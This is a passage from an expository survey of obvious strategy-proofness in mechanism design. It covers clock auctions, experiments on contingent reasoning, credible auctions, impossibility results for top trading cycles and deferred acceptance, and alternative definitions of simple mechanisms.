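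Of the 60 subjects who played 45 rounds without feedback, only about a fifth learned to vote Blue consistently. About half of the 58 subjects who received feedback after every round did. Many of the others voted for whichever colour was more common in the jar.

Another 58 subjects saw the computers' votes before casting their own. When the computers disagreed, the ball had to be blue, so a vote for Blue was certain to earn $2, and 78 per cent answered correctly. Esponda and Vespa then asked the successful subjects how to vote without seeing the computers' votes, and 79 per cent of them got it wrong. Most of these subjects could draw the right conclusion from an event they had observed but not from the same event as a hypothetical. Li sees the same difference between watching a clock and submitting a sealed bid.

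In private-value auctions, rivals' bids carry no information about what the item is worth, so it matters whether the difficulty persists when other players know nothing useful. Esponda and Vespa tested this in a third version, where the computers' votes depended on each other but not on the ball. They changed the payment rule so that subjects still had to work out which combinations of votes were possible, and 65 per cent of the 61 subjects failed.

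Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, separated the effect of having many cases to consider from the effect of uncertainty about which one applies. They replaced the single company of unknown value with several companies of known value, all of which received the same bid. Subjects still had to consider each company, but they chose better when there was no uncertainty, so the number of cases is only part of the difficulty. Niederle and Vespa review this and related work in *Cognitive Limitations* (2023).

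### Promises that a bidder can check

Li's second theorem connects obvious strategy-proofness to a different concern, whether participants can trust the person running the mechanism. Suppose a bidder submits $10 in a second-price auction and the highest rival bid is $7. The auctioneer, who sees both bids, announces that the second-highest bid was $9.90 and collects that amount. The winner sees only the result and the price, which are consistent with an honest auction in which a rival bid $9.90. Bidders who expect this trick should bid below their values, as they would in a first-price auction.

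Li imagines a planner who communicates privately with one participant at a time. The planner sends a question with a list of acceptable answers, receives a reply, and can repeat this any number of times before announcing an outcome. Participants see only their own exchanges and the outcome. The planner can make each participant a promise, but only one whose violation the participant has some chance of detecting. Li calls this a bilateral commitment.

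The planner can promise a bidder "You will never pay more than your bid" but not "You will pay the second-highest bid", because the bidder never sees the other bids and could not check the second promise. The planner also cannot promise to approach people in a particular order, since participants do not see when the others act.

The theorem is that a planner can carry out a choice rule with such promises if and only if the rule has an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. Truthful play must be best for each participant whatever the others do, and whatever the planner does within the promise made to that participant. A promise that one participant can check alone amounts to a promise to run one of a set of mechanisms that look the same to that participant. Truthful play must therefore be dominant in every mechanism in the set, which, by the first theorem, is the condition for obvious dominance.

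This protects the bidder's incentives but doesn't prevent overcharging. A dishonest auctioneer could also invent a rival in a clock auction and keep the price rising to $9.90. A bidder with a value of $10 would pay too much, but staying would still have been the right choice, since leaving earlier would have earned nothing.

In *Credible Auctions*, Mohammad Akbarpour and Li (2020) call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot profit by breaking the rules in ways that no single bidder would detect. The second-price auction is not credible, because an auctioneer who has seen the winning bid can charge almost all of it without risk. In a clock auction, an auctioneer who invents a rival does not know when the last real bidder will leave, and if that bidder leaves, the item goes unsold. Under standard assumptions about bidders' values, and with a minimum price that maximizes revenue, inventing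 a rival is not profitable. They show that, among revenue-maximizing auctions in which only winners pay, the clock auction is the only credible one that is also strategy-proof, and the first-price auction is the only credible one in which everyone submits a single sealed bid.

### Recognizing a strategy and finding it

The first theorem describes what an agent can verify about a strategy it is already considering. Li concedes that the theorem does not explain how the agent came to consider that strategy. When a mechanism has many moves, the truthful plan may be hard to find even though it would pass every comparison. A winning line in chess is an extreme case. Li suggests that a well-designed mechanism may solve this problem by drawing participants' attention to the right strategy.

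Li also acknowledges that the theory does not account for wording. Every question in a multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant answer, because the correct option is certain to earn the mark and the others earn nothing, but this does not help a student who cannot do the mathematics. The theory assumes that participants know which outcomes can follow each action, and a designer can label the actions in ways that hide this information.

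People may not recognize the right strategy even when it is shown to them, at least when the reasoning involves hypothetical cases. Late in their experiment, Esponda and Vespa gave subjects a written explanation of why Blue was the right vote. Among those who had received no feedback, the share who voted correctly in all of the next four rounds rose from 28 to 57 per cent. Among all subjects, with and without feedback, 75 per cent were correct in the first of these rounds, which was identical to the example in the explanation, but many of them went wrong when the colours were swapped.

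## What can be made obviously strategy-proof, and at what cost

The clock auction is meant to sell an item to whoever values it most. Designers with a different aim have to ask whether any obviously strategy-proof mechanism achieves it and, if none does, what they would lose by compromising.

### Personal clocks

The most complete results cover problems in which each participant is either in or out of the allocation and money can change hands. One example is a single-item auction, where the winner is in and everyone else is out. Others are a playground that either the whole neighbourhood gets or nobody does, and a purchase from suppliers who each have one unit to sell.

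For ordinary strategy-proofness, the designer only needs a monotone rule, meaning that a higher value never moves a participant out of the allocation. Obvious strategy-proofness demands more. Li proves that in these problems every obviously strategy-proof mechanism, once pruned of positions that play never reaches, is a personal-clock auction. For a buyer, it works like this:

1. The mechanism fixes a payment for leaving, usually zero, and quotes a price for winning.
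2. The buyer quits or continues. A buyer who quits is out for good and receives the fixed payment.
3. A buyer who continues either wins at the quoted price or sees a higher one, and can then quit.

The designer can vary the rest. Prices can rise in steps of any size, differ between buyers and depend on what other buyers have done. The designer can reveal any amount of information about the other buyers, and can force a buyer out as long as that buyer still receives the fixed payment. The designer can also ask departing buyers how much they valued the item and use the answers to decide what happens to everyone else, because a buyer who has left can't gain by lying.

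The price must never fall, however. Suppose a bidder who values the item at $10 sees a price of $12 and knows that it might later drop to $8. Leaving earns nothing and staying might earn $2, so leaving is not obviously dominant. Staying is not obviously dominant either, because the bidder might win at $12 and lose $2. The same problem would arise if a payment for leaving might grow, since bidders who ought to leave might wait for a larger one.

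In a clock auction for sellers, the price falls instead of rising. Suppose a city wants to buy one of several vacant plots, and one owner values hers at $60,000. The city opens with an offer of $100,000 and lowers it step by step. At each offer, she can quit, keeping the plot and receiving nothing, or continue, in which case the city either buys at the current offer or lowers it again. At $80,000, quitting gains her nothing, and staying until the offer reaches $60,000 cannot leave her worse off. Below $60,000, staying can bring a loss but never a gain.

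In the American broadcast incentive auction, the government bought back television stations' spectrum rights through falling offers, which were personal clocks of this kind. When the software could no longer find room on the air for a station, that station's offer stopped falling and the government bought its rights at that price. Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal, who analysed the format, call it a deferred-acceptance clock auction because the auctioneer only rejects sellers along the way and accepts whoever remains at the end. The standard strategy-proof alternative is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which picks the allocation with the highest total value and charges participants for the loss they cause the others. Finding that allocation can be computationally infeasible when goods interact as closely as television channels do, whereas a clock auction can use an approximately optimal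 allocation without weakening anyone's incentives.

### Trading without money

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara own flats A, B and C respectively and might like to swap. Top trading cycles is a standard procedure for arranging swaps. Everyone points to the owner of their favourite flat, possibly themselves. Because the number of people is finite, the pointing must form at least one closed loop. Everyone in a loop takes the flat of the person they are pointing to and leaves. The others repeat the process with the remaining flats.

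Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that truthful pointing is a dominant strategy in top trading cycles. Nor can any group make all its members better off by lying together. Yet Li shows that with three or more owners, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism implements top trading cycles. In the proof, each owner has one of only two possible rankings.

| Owner | One possible ranking | The other |
|---|---|---|
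| Ann | B, C, A | C, B, A |
| Ben | C, A, B | A, C, B |
| Cara | A, B, C | B, A, C |

1. If a mechanism were obviously strategy-proof for all rankings, its pruned version would be obviously strategy-proof for these.
2. The final allocation depends on the rankings, so someone must be the first to make a real choice. Say it is Ann, and that she likes B best.
3. If she acts truthfully, Ben might turn out to want C and Cara to want B. Those two swap, and Ann is left with A, her last choice.
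4. If she acts as if she liked C best, Cara might turn out to want A. Ann and Cara swap, and Ann gets C.
5. Ann prefers C to A, so the best result of lying is better than the worst result of the truth. The same argument applies if Ben or Cara goes first, so nobody can.

Ann has no reason to lie, because whenever lying would get her C, telling the truth would get her B. But she can only see this by working through the cases. With two owners the problem disappears, because each can say whether they want to swap, and anyone who says no keeps their flat for certain.

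The second-price rule is obviously strategy-proof when run as a clock auction, but no format makes top trading cycles obviously strategy-proof.

### Deferred acceptance and stable matchings

Deferred acceptance, in which schools hold their best applicants provisionally, fails in the same way. It is attractive mainly because it produces stable matchings, in which no applicant and school would both rather have each other than what they got. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, asked whether any mechanism could produce stable matchings and be obviously strategy-proof. Earlier theorems had shown that a stable mechanism is strategy-proof for applicants only if it produces the same outcome as deferred acceptance, so that outcome was the only candidate.

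They found a counterexample with three applicants and three schools. The schools' priorities form a cycle: Hill ranks Ann, Ben, Cara; Park ranks Ben, Cara, Ann; and Lake ranks Cara, Ann, Ben. As before, each applicant has one of two possible lists.

| Applicant | One possible list | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park, Hill, Lake | Lake, Park, Hill |
| Ben | Lake, Park, Hill | Hill, Lake, Park |
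| Cara | Hill, Lake, Park | Park, Hill, Lake |

Suppose Ann must act first and her favourite is Park. If she names Park and Cara also wants it, Park admits Cara and Ann gets Hill, her second choice. Suppose instead that Ann names Lake, while Ben and Cara both want Hill. Hill holds Ben and rejects Cara, who applies to Lake and displaces Ann, who then applies to Park and gets in. Ann can therefore get a better school by lying in one case than by telling the truth in another, so truthfulness is not obviously dominant for her. Because the priorities are circular, the same is true of Ben or Cara if either acts first.

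The result carries over to any larger market in which three schools and three applicants have this pattern. In a large market with random priorities, the pattern almost certainly occurs. If the number of applicants also does not grow too fast relative to the number of schools, no stable mechanism is likely to be obviously strategy-proof for more than two applicants.

Ashlagi and Gonczarowski conclude that a better explanation of deferred acceptance may not prevent the mistakes applicants make in practice, so officials need applicants to trust their advice. The theorem supports a narrower claim, that no format for deferred acceptance lets applicants see that honesty is safe without contingent reasoning. It doesn't establish how many applicants could follow that reasoning if someone explained it step by step.

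An obviously strategy-proof version does exist when the schools' priorities are similar enough. Priorities contain a cycle if one school ranks a above b and b above c, while another ranks c above a. Without cycles, the applicants fall into groups of one or two, and every school ranks the groups in the same order. Schools can disagree only about the order within a pair. A mechanism can then deal with the groups in turn. Someone alone in a group picks any remaining school. For a pair, say Ann and Ben, it proceeds as follows:

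1. It asks Ann whether her favourite is one of the schools that rank her first. If so, she gets it, and Ben picks from the rest.
2. If not, it asks Ben the same question about the schools that rank him first. If he takes one, Ann picks from the rest.
3. If neither takes a school, each one's favourite must be a school that ranks the other first. They cannot want the same school, so both get their favourites.

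Ann risks nothing by truthfully saying that her favourite is elsewhere, because if she doesn't get it, she can still attend any school that ranks her first.

Deferred acceptance can be obviously strategy-proof even when priorities are not acyclic. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski left open exactly which priorities make it so, and Thomas (2020) answered the question in *Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof*. The only cyclic priorities that work contain a restricted kind of cycle, in which all schools but two have identical lists and those two differ from the rest only by swapping certain adjacent applicants. In one of Thomas's examples, four of six schools rank the applicants a, b, c, d, e, f. The fifth ranks them a, c, b, e, d, f, and the sixth b, a, d, c, f, e.

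Few real systems come close to this. Thomas's classification rules out an obviously strategy-proof version whenever three pupils each have the highest priority among the three at a different school. A city that gives priority to children who live near a school will have many such trios. Thomas had hoped to find useful new cases but concluded that the field needs other definitions of simplicity for practical matching mechanisms.

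### Taking something for certain, or passing

The mechanism for pairs lets participants either take something for certain or wait. *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2023) shows that, in settings without money where participants might have a wide enough range of preferences, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is equivalent to a game of this kind, called a "millipede game". On each turn, a player can "clinch" one of a set of outcomes, which means receiving it for certain and leaving. The player may also be able to pass and stay in the game, where better outcomes might become available.

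Serial dictatorship with turn-taking is the simplest example, since each player takes their favourite remaining object on their only turn. By contrast, some millipede games require players to look many moves ahead to see that passing is safe. Pycia and Troyan compare these games to chess, where a winning strategy can be obviously dominant but very hard to find.

A designer who also wants efficiency and fairness has even less choice. The 2016 draft of Pycia and Troyan's paper, *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, shows that random priority is effectively the only mechanism that is obviously strategy-proof, efficient and symmetric. Efficient means that no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off, and symmetric means that the rules treat all participants alike. Under random priority, a lottery sets the order in which participants choose. This result may help explain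 why such lotteries are so common.

### Testing a choice rule

The two impossibility proofs above each use a set of possible preferences for which there is no safe first question. Golowich and Li show that a proof of this form is always available, and they turn it into an algorithm.

The algorithm starts from a table of every participant's payoff for every combination of preferences. It looks for an obvious yes-or-no question about one participant's preferences. A question is obvious if, whichever answer is true, every outcome that could follow the true answer is at least as good for that participant as every outcome that could follow the false one. The answer narrows the set of possible preferences, and the algorithm looks for another obvious question. If this continues until the preferences are fully known, the questions make up an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. If the algorithm runs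 out of obvious questions before then, no such mechanism exists.

The algorithm never has to go back and try a different question, because an obvious question stays obvious when the set of possible preferences shrinks, just as pruning preserves obvious dominance. It therefore avoids searching through the exponentially many game trees. Its running time grows more slowly than the square of the table's size, while testing ordinary strategy-proofness takes time proportional to the table's size.

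The table can be enormous. Ten applicants who each have six possible rankings of three schools produce more than 60 million combinations. If the designer uses a shorter description of the rule, as a circuit of logical operations, both tests are co-NP-complete, which means they are about equally hard and no known method is fast on all large cases. Golowich and Li conclude that requiring obvious strategy-proofness adds little to the computation the designer must do.

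### Selling several goods

When no obviously strategy-proof mechanism achieves the best outcome, a designer can ask how close such a mechanism can come. For auctions, the usual measure is welfare, the total value buyers get from the goods they receive. Payments do not count, because they only move money from one person to another.

Posted prices are an obviously strategy-proof option. Buyers arrive one at a time and take whatever they like from the remaining goods at fixed prices, so they know exactly what each choice brings. Michal Feldman, Nick Gravin and Brendan Lucier proved in 2014 that suitable prices secure at least half of the best possible welfare on average, under three conditions. The seller must know the probability distribution from which each buyer's values come, the buyers' values must be independent, and the goods must not be worth more together than apart. (The exact condition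 on the goods is somewhat stricter.)

In the proof for a single item, let M be the expected highest value among the buyers, and set the price at p = M/2. Let q be the probability that the item sells.

- The seller earns pq on average.
- Each buyer finds the item unsold with a probability of at least 1 − q. The buyers' average gains therefore add up to at least (1 − q)(M − p), which equals (1 − q)p.
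- Revenue and gains together come to at least pq + (1 − q)p = p, which is half of M.

Without knowledge of the distribution, the guarantee has to hold for every possible combination of values, and it is much weaker. The trivial solution is to sell all the goods as one bundle in a clock auction. With m goods and n bidders, the best allocation has at most min(m, n) winners, so at least one of them receives at least 1/min(m, n) of the total value. The winner of the bundle values it at least that highly. With 10 goods and 20 bidders, this guarantees a tenth of the best possible welfare.

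Ron (2023), in *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, shows that no deterministic obviously strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee more welfare, even when preferences are very simple. The result covers additive bidders, who value a bundle at the sum of their values for its parts, and unit-demand bidders, who want only one good. It assumes that bidders never pay more than their value and that the mechanism never pays them. Under ordinary strategy-proofness, the VCG mechanism maximizes welfare for both types of bidder. For additive bidders, it is equivalent to a separate second-price auction for each good.

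Running a separate clock auction for each good is not obviously strategy-proof. Consider a bidder who values each of two paintings at $10, while the clock for the first stands at $6. If she stays, she might lose both auctions, whereas if she leaves, she might win the second painting for $1. The second auction is irrelevant to her decision in the first, but obvious strategy-proofness compares the worst case from staying with the best case from leaving across both auctions. Bade and Gonczarowski had shown earlier that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee the efficient outcome, even with two additive bidders and two goods.

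A version of Ron's argument for identical goods shows why no mechanism can do better. Two bidders compete for two licences. Each bidder either wants a single licence, valued at $1 or $101, or needs both, valuing the pair at $100 or $10,000. To guarantee more than half of the best welfare, a mechanism must give one licence each to two $1 bidders. It must give both licences to a bidder who needs both when the rival is a $1 bidder, and to a $10,000 bidder when the rival is a $101 bidder. Suppose Omar, who values a single licence at $101, is asked the first question that might reveal whether a bidder is a $1, $101 or $10,000 type.

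- If he is truthful, his rival might be a $10,000 bidder, and he would get nothing.
- If he poses as a $1 bidder, his rival might be one too. He would then win a licence for at most $1 and gain at least $100.
- If he poses as a $10,000 bidder against a $1 rival, he wins both licences. He pays at most $100, because a bidder who values the pair at $100 would also have to win them, and a strategy-proof mechanism cannot charge two types different prices for the same result against the same rival. Omar gains at least $1.

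Truth-telling is therefore not obviously dominant if the first question separates the $101 type from either of the others. No first question can distinguish the three types, although the mechanism must treat them differently.

One exception is when additive bidders can value each good at only zero, a low amount or a high amount, in which case posted prices achieve the best welfare. The seller sets every price at the low amount, and bidders first take the goods they value highly, then those they are indifferent about buying. Earlier researchers also found better guarantees for bidders who each want one particular bundle, provided the seller already knows which bundle.

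The seller can recover much of the loss by randomizing. Ron and Schoepflin (2025) observe in *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that Ron's proof works because the mechanism has no information about the other bidders when it asks its first question. They therefore set aside a random sample of bidders, who cannot win anything and so have no reason to lie about their values. The seller uses the sampled bidders' answers to set prices for everyone else.

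For identical goods, their mechanism first tosses a coin. On heads, it sells everything as one bundle in a clock auction, in case a single bidder accounts for a large part of the possible welfare. On tails, it assigns each bidder with equal probability to one of two groups, the sample or the market. It calculates the highest welfare the sample could achieve with all the goods, divides it by ten times the number of goods, and offers the goods to the market group at that price per unit.

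The table gives the results as factors. A factor of 4 means the mechanism guarantees at least a quarter of the best possible welfare, and a factor of 1 means it guarantees all of it.

| Bidders | Best factor without randomization | Factor reached with randomization | Limit for any randomized mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | min(m, n) | 4 | 8/7 |
| Unit-demand | min(m, n) | about 2.72 | 8/7 |
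| Want a fixed number of identical goods, known only to them | min(m, n) | 400 | 6/5 |

The factor of 400 is mainly of theoretical interest. It stays the same however large the auction becomes, but it beats the single bundle only in auctions with more than 400 goods and 400 bidders. The limit of 8/7 means that no randomized mechanism can guarantee more than 87.5 per cent of the best welfare. Bidders do not have to think about the odds, because they have an obviously dominant strategy whatever the result of the random draw. Such a lottery helps a seller who wants a guarantee against every possible combination of values, but a seller who knows the distribution of values does at least as well with the best single mechanism in it.

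### Whether simple mechanisms are worth the cost

All these costs assume that a designer facing unsophisticated participants will use an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. Jiangtao Li (not Shengwu Li, who proposed the concept) and Piotr Dworczak question this premise in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?* (2024). They assume only that participants avoid obviously dominated strategies, meaning those whose best outcome is no better than the worst outcome of some alternative. If a mechanism is not obviously strategy-proof, some participants have several strategies left, and the designer cannot predict which they will choose. But the designer may not need to know if every possible choice leads to a better result than the best obviously strategy-proof mechanism.

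Their main example is a platform that earns a fee when two traders exchange an asset. Trader A values the asset at $0 or $2, and trader B values it at $1 or $3. Either trader can buy or sell, and the buyer pays a $1 fee on top of the price. The best obviously strategy-proof mechanism asks A to sell at $0 and, if A refuses, asks B to sell at $1. Both refuse when A's value is $2 and B's is $3, and then there is no trade. This has a probability of two-fifths, so the platform earns 60 cents on average.

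With a third step, in which the platform asks A to sell at $2 if B has refused, a trader A with a value of $0 no longer has an obvious choice. Accepting the first offer brings A nothing, while refusing might lead to a sale at $2 or to a forced purchase that loses $2. A trade takes place whatever A does, so the platform always earns $1.

Part of the platform's extra profit comes from traders who may lose money. When Li and Dworczak require that no strategy a participant might reasonably choose be worse than staying out, the simple mechanism in this example is no longer beaten in every case. They also prove that no complex mechanism is certain to earn the seller of a single item more revenue than the clock auction, as long as each bidder has some strategy that is clearly better than staying out.

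A complex mechanism can also benefit the participants. Suppose two voters must choose between a, b and c, and the designer cares most about the less satisfied voter. The best obviously strategy-proof mechanism lets one voter decide alone. The designer could instead let the first voter choose a, choose b, or have the second voter choose between a and c. Only a first voter who ranks the options c, b, a has no obvious choice, since letting the second voter choose could lead to the first voter's best or worst option. Li and Dworczak show that, whatever this voter does, the designer does better on average than by letting one voter decide alone.

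A weaker argument against simple mechanisms applies even to the clock auction. The seller could let bidders jump ahead by offering more than the current price. If the clock stands at $3, a bidder who values the item at $10 might offer $8. This jump is not obviously dominated, because winning at $8 would bring a $2 profit, while staying in normally might bring nothing. A bidder capable of contingent reasoning would see that jumping never helps. The seller earns the same as before if nobody jumps and more on average if somebody does.

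This argument treats every strategy that is not obviously dominated as one that people might use. Taken literally, that includes accepting a bet on a coin that almost always lands the wrong way, which is Li and Dworczak's own example. They reply that sellers offer unattractive options hoping some customers will take them, and that the seller loses nothing if no one does. They suggest a laboratory comparison of clock auctions with and without jump bids, which would show whether bidders fall for the extra option.

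## Other definitions of a simple mechanism

Obvious strategy-proofness rules out deferred acceptance in most school systems but counts some chess positions as simple. Economists have therefore proposed other definitions, which differ mainly in what they assume participants cannot do. In Li and Dworczak's classification, ordinary strategy-proofness suits people who cannot predict what others will do, obvious strategy-proofness suits people who cannot reason contingently, and a stronger version suits people who lack foresight.

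### Participants who cannot plan ahead

In a chess position from which White can force a win, a winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst outcome is a win and no departure from it can bring anything better. Yet Li notes that chess players often miss such wins, even in positions that computers have solved. Obvious dominance compares complete plans, so it assumes that players can work out all their own later moves.

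Pycia and Troyan drop this assumption. Their players plan only for the moves within a planning horizon and may revise the plan at their next turn. A plan is simply dominant if its worst outcome is at least as good as the best outcome of any plan that starts with a different action. The worst and best cases cover everything the others might do, and also everything the player might do beyond the horizon. Three horizons matter most:

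- With an unlimited horizon, players can plan all their own future moves, and the standard is obvious strategy-proofness.
- With a horizon of one move beyond the present one, the standard is one-step simplicity.
- With no planning beyond the present move, the standard is strong obvious strategy-proofness (strong OSP).

The clock bidder from the earlier example has a value of $10 and faces a price of $6. A bidder who cannot count on their own later moves might stay too long, win at $14 and lose $4. Leaving guarantees zero, so staying is not strongly obviously dominant. A bidder who can look one step ahead can plan to stay now and leave at $7. That plan never loses money, so it is at least as good as leaving now. At $7 the bidder replaces it with a plan to leave at $8, and so on up to $10. Each new plan contradicts the previous one, but together they produce truthful bidding.

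Chess fails both of the stricter standards. After the right move White might blunder later, and after a wrong move Black might.

One-step simplicity adds no restriction where personal clocks are the only obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, because personal clocks already satisfy it. In settings without money, it rules out the millipede games that require long foresight. Strong OSP is much more restrictive. It allows each participant essentially one move that affects their payoff, a choice from a menu that may include prices. Posted prices and serial dictatorship with turn-taking meet this standard, so posted prices count as simpler than clock auctions. Posted prices also suit people who worry about their own future mistakes or whose preferences change over time.

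### Participants who can hold some behaviour fixed

Other definitions fall between ordinary and obvious strategy-proofness. Zhang and Levin let people sort the possible circumstances into groups. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2024), in *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition*, sort the participants instead. For each combination of strategies that the others in a participant's group might use, the participant's worst outcome from being truthful must be at least as good as their best outcome from departing from the truth, where worst and best are taken over everything that people outside the group might do. The condition is ordinary strategy-proofness if everyone belongs to one group and obvious strategy-proofness if everyone is alone. The idea is that people who can talk beforehand may find one another's behaviour easier to reason about.

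In their example, which takes a little unpacking, five voters choose between two options, here a pool and a park:

1. Voters 1 and 2 vote without seeing each other's vote. If they agree, their choice wins.
2. If only voter 1 chose the pool, voter 3 decides.
3. If only voter 2 chose the pool, the pool wins only if voters 4 and 5 both choose it.

Suppose voter 1 wants the pool. If voter 2 votes for the pool, voter 1 can guarantee it by doing the same. If voter 2 votes for the park, voting for the park too guarantees the park, but if voter 1 votes for the pool, the pool could still win. Voter 1 should therefore vote for the pool either way, without having to consider voters 3, 4 and 5. But a voter who cannot hold voter 2's choice fixed sees only that either vote could lead to either outcome. This rule has no obviously strategy-proof mechanism, but it passes the weaker test if voters 1 and 2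 are in the same group.

### Scoring the complexity that remains

Lea Nagel and Roberto Saitto replace the yes-or-no classification with a score for every strategy-proof mechanism. Zhang gives a simplified version of their procedure:

1. Merge a player's consecutive turns if nothing learned between them rules out a payoff that truthful play could have brought.
2. At each remaining turn, discard any action whose best possible payoff is no better than the worst possible payoff of another remaining action. Repeat until there is nothing left to discard.
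3. Count the actions that survive. The score is the highest count at any turn, for any player with any preferences.

In Zhang's small second-price auction, bids range from $0 to $7 and a tie means no sale. A bidder with a positive value can discard only the $0 bid, which never wins. Every other bid might win at a price of $0, and every bid might lose. Seven bids remain, so the score is 7. In the clock version, the bidder's only choice is whether to stay or leave, so the score is 2.

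A score lets a designer compare mechanisms when none is obviously strategy-proof. Nagel and Saitto show that when selling several identical units, Lawrence Ausubel's auction is the simplest way to reach the VCG outcome. As the price rises, bidders state how many units they still want, and a bidder secures a unit at the current price as soon as the others' demand leaves one available.

A designer may also give up dominance in exchange for transparency. Nagel and Saitto (2025), in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, point out that preserving dominance often means hiding earlier moves, although seeing those moves can make people's behaviour more reliable. Their alternative requires each participant to have a strategy that would be dominant if the others could not react to what they see. It also requires that whenever everyone uses such a strategy, no one can gain by switching alone, whatever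 the participants' preferences.

The second-price auction with spoken bids meets the first condition but fails the second. A rival who values the item at $7 can answer a bid of $10 with $9.90 and a bid of $11 with $2 and be no worse off, because a bidder with that value should lose to either bid. But as shown earlier, these answers give an opening bidder who values the item at $10 a reason to announce $11.

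### Participants who cannot reason about others' beliefs

Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li (2019) consider mechanisms in which people may have no dominant strategy. Participants can estimate what the others' preferences are likely to be, which is called a first-order belief, but not what the others believe about them. A strategy is dominated if another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. A strategy is robust for a given first-order belief if it is a best response whenever the others avoid dominated strategies. A mechanism is strategically simple if every participant has a robust strategy for every first-order belief.

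Li illustrates the idea with a buyer and a seller who each name a price and trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose they trade halfway between the two prices. This mechanism is not strategically simple, because the seller's best price depends on the buyer's price, which depends on what the buyer thinks the seller will name, and so on without end.

If the buyer and seller trade at the seller's price, the buyer's only sensible choice is to name their true value. Suppose the seller's cost is $3 and the seller thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to be any whole number from $0 to $10. A price of $7 sells with probability 4/11 and earns about $1.45 on average, more than any other whole-dollar price. The seller has no dominant strategy but needs only a belief about the buyer's value to choose a price.

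Every strategy-proof mechanism is strategically simple, including the second-price auction. The definition therefore extends the set of usable mechanisms but cannot explain why people bid better in a clock auction than in a second-price auction.

### Participants who notice only obvious lies

Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill (2020) also study mechanisms that are not strategy-proof. They call a profitable lie an obvious manipulation if its worst case is better than the worst case of telling the truth, or if its best case is better than the best case of telling the truth.

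In a first-price auction, a bidder who values the item at $10 and bids $10 always earns zero. A bid of $8 might earn $2, so it is an obvious manipulation. Now suppose the seller adds a rule that the winner pays nothing if every rival bids $0. The best case of a truthful bid is then a free item worth $10, which no other bid can beat, and no bid can guarantee more than zero. A bid of $8 is no longer an obvious manipulation, but it still earns $2 if the highest rival bid is $6. A mechanism without obvious manipulations can therefore still reward bidders who think a little harder. In *Willy Wonka Mechanisms*, Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre design auctions without obvious manipulations, including some that aim to maximize revenue.

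### Comparing a strategy with its neighbours

Linchen Zhang (not the co-author of Zhang and Levin) argues that the definitions based on worst and best cases overlook another way to find a dominant strategy, which is to compare it only with similar ones. For the bidder with a value of $3.50 in the auction with whole-dollar bids, comparing $4 with $7 takes three cases, but two neighbouring bids lead to different results in only one, when the highest rival bid equals the lower of the two. The higher bid then wins at that price, and the lower bid ties and wins nothing.

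| Neighbouring bids | Highest rival bid that matters | Profit from the higher bid | Better bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 and $1 | $0 | $3.50 | $1 |
| $1 and $2 | $1 | $2.50 | $2 |
| $2 and $3 | $2 | $1.50 | $3 |
| $3 and $4 | $3 | $0.50 | $4 |
| $4 and $5 | $4 | −$0.50 | $4 |
| $5 and $6 | $5 | −$1.50 | $5 |
| $6 and $7 | $6 | −$2.50 | $6 |

The better of any two neighbouring bids is the one closer to $4, so a bidder who starts at any bid and keeps moving to the better neighbour will end at $4, the dominant bid.

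Zhang's general definition starts from a neighbour relation, which lists the pairs of strategies that a participant compares. One strategy improves on another if it is at least as good in every case and strictly better in at least one. A mechanism is local improvement solvable if, for every participant and all possible preferences, repeated moves from any starting strategy to an improving neighbour always end at a dominant strategy. If all pairs of strategies are neighbours, this condition is ordinary strategy-proofness. It becomes stronger when there are fewer neighbours.

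A dominant strategy can exist without a path of step-by-step improvements leading to it. Suppose someone chooses among three options in a row that pay $1, $0 and $2. The third option is the best, but a person at the first who compares it only with the second will see no reason to move.

For ranked lists, Zhang treats two lists as neighbours if they differ only by a swap of two adjacent entries. In a strategy-proof mechanism without a random element, where any ranking might be someone's true one, such a swap can only change the result from one of the two swapped objects to the other. The argument is short:

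1. Suppose one list puts Hill directly above Park, a second list reverses them, and the two lists bring different schools.
2. Someone whose true ranking is the first list must prefer the school it brings, or they would gain by submitting the second.
3. Someone whose true ranking is the second list must likewise prefer the school that it brings.
4. The two rankings therefore disagree about these schools. Hill and Park are the only pair they disagree about, so these must be the two schools.

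An applicant who prefers Hill to Park can thus improve any list that puts Park directly above Hill by swapping the two. Repeating such swaps leads to the true ranking. Serial dictatorship, top trading cycles and deferred acceptance all pass Zhang's test, although the last two usually cannot be made obviously strategy-proof.

The result requires that every adjacent swap could matter in some case. Suppose an applicant knows they are second in a serial dictatorship, and their true ranking is a, b, c, d. Submitting the list a, c, d, b is a mistake, because if the first person takes a, the applicant gets c instead of b. But no single adjacent swap improves the list. Swapping d and b changes nothing for someone who is second, and either of the other two swaps makes it worse.

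### Four standards in one table

Zhang also classifies four standards by two criteria. The first is whether the participant compares actions case by case or compares one action's worst case with another's best case. The second is whether the comparison assumes the participant's own other moves go as planned or must hold whatever those moves are.

| | Own other moves as planned | Own other moves arbitrary |
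|---|---|---|
| Case by case | Strategy-proof | Action-proof |
| Worst case against best case | Obviously strategy-proof | Strongly obviously strategy-proof |

Zhang adds action-proofness, which requires that at every turn the recommended strategy reaches, the recommended action does at least as well as any other in every case, whatever the participant does at their other turns. Participants then don't need to plan ahead, but they still need contingent reasoning.

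Strong OSP implies the other three standards, and each of the four implies ordinary strategy-proofness. Obvious strategy-proofness and action-proofness do not imply each other. In a second-price auction each bidder moves only once, so action-proofness is the same as strategy-proofness. The auction is therefore action-proof, but it is not obviously strategy-proof.

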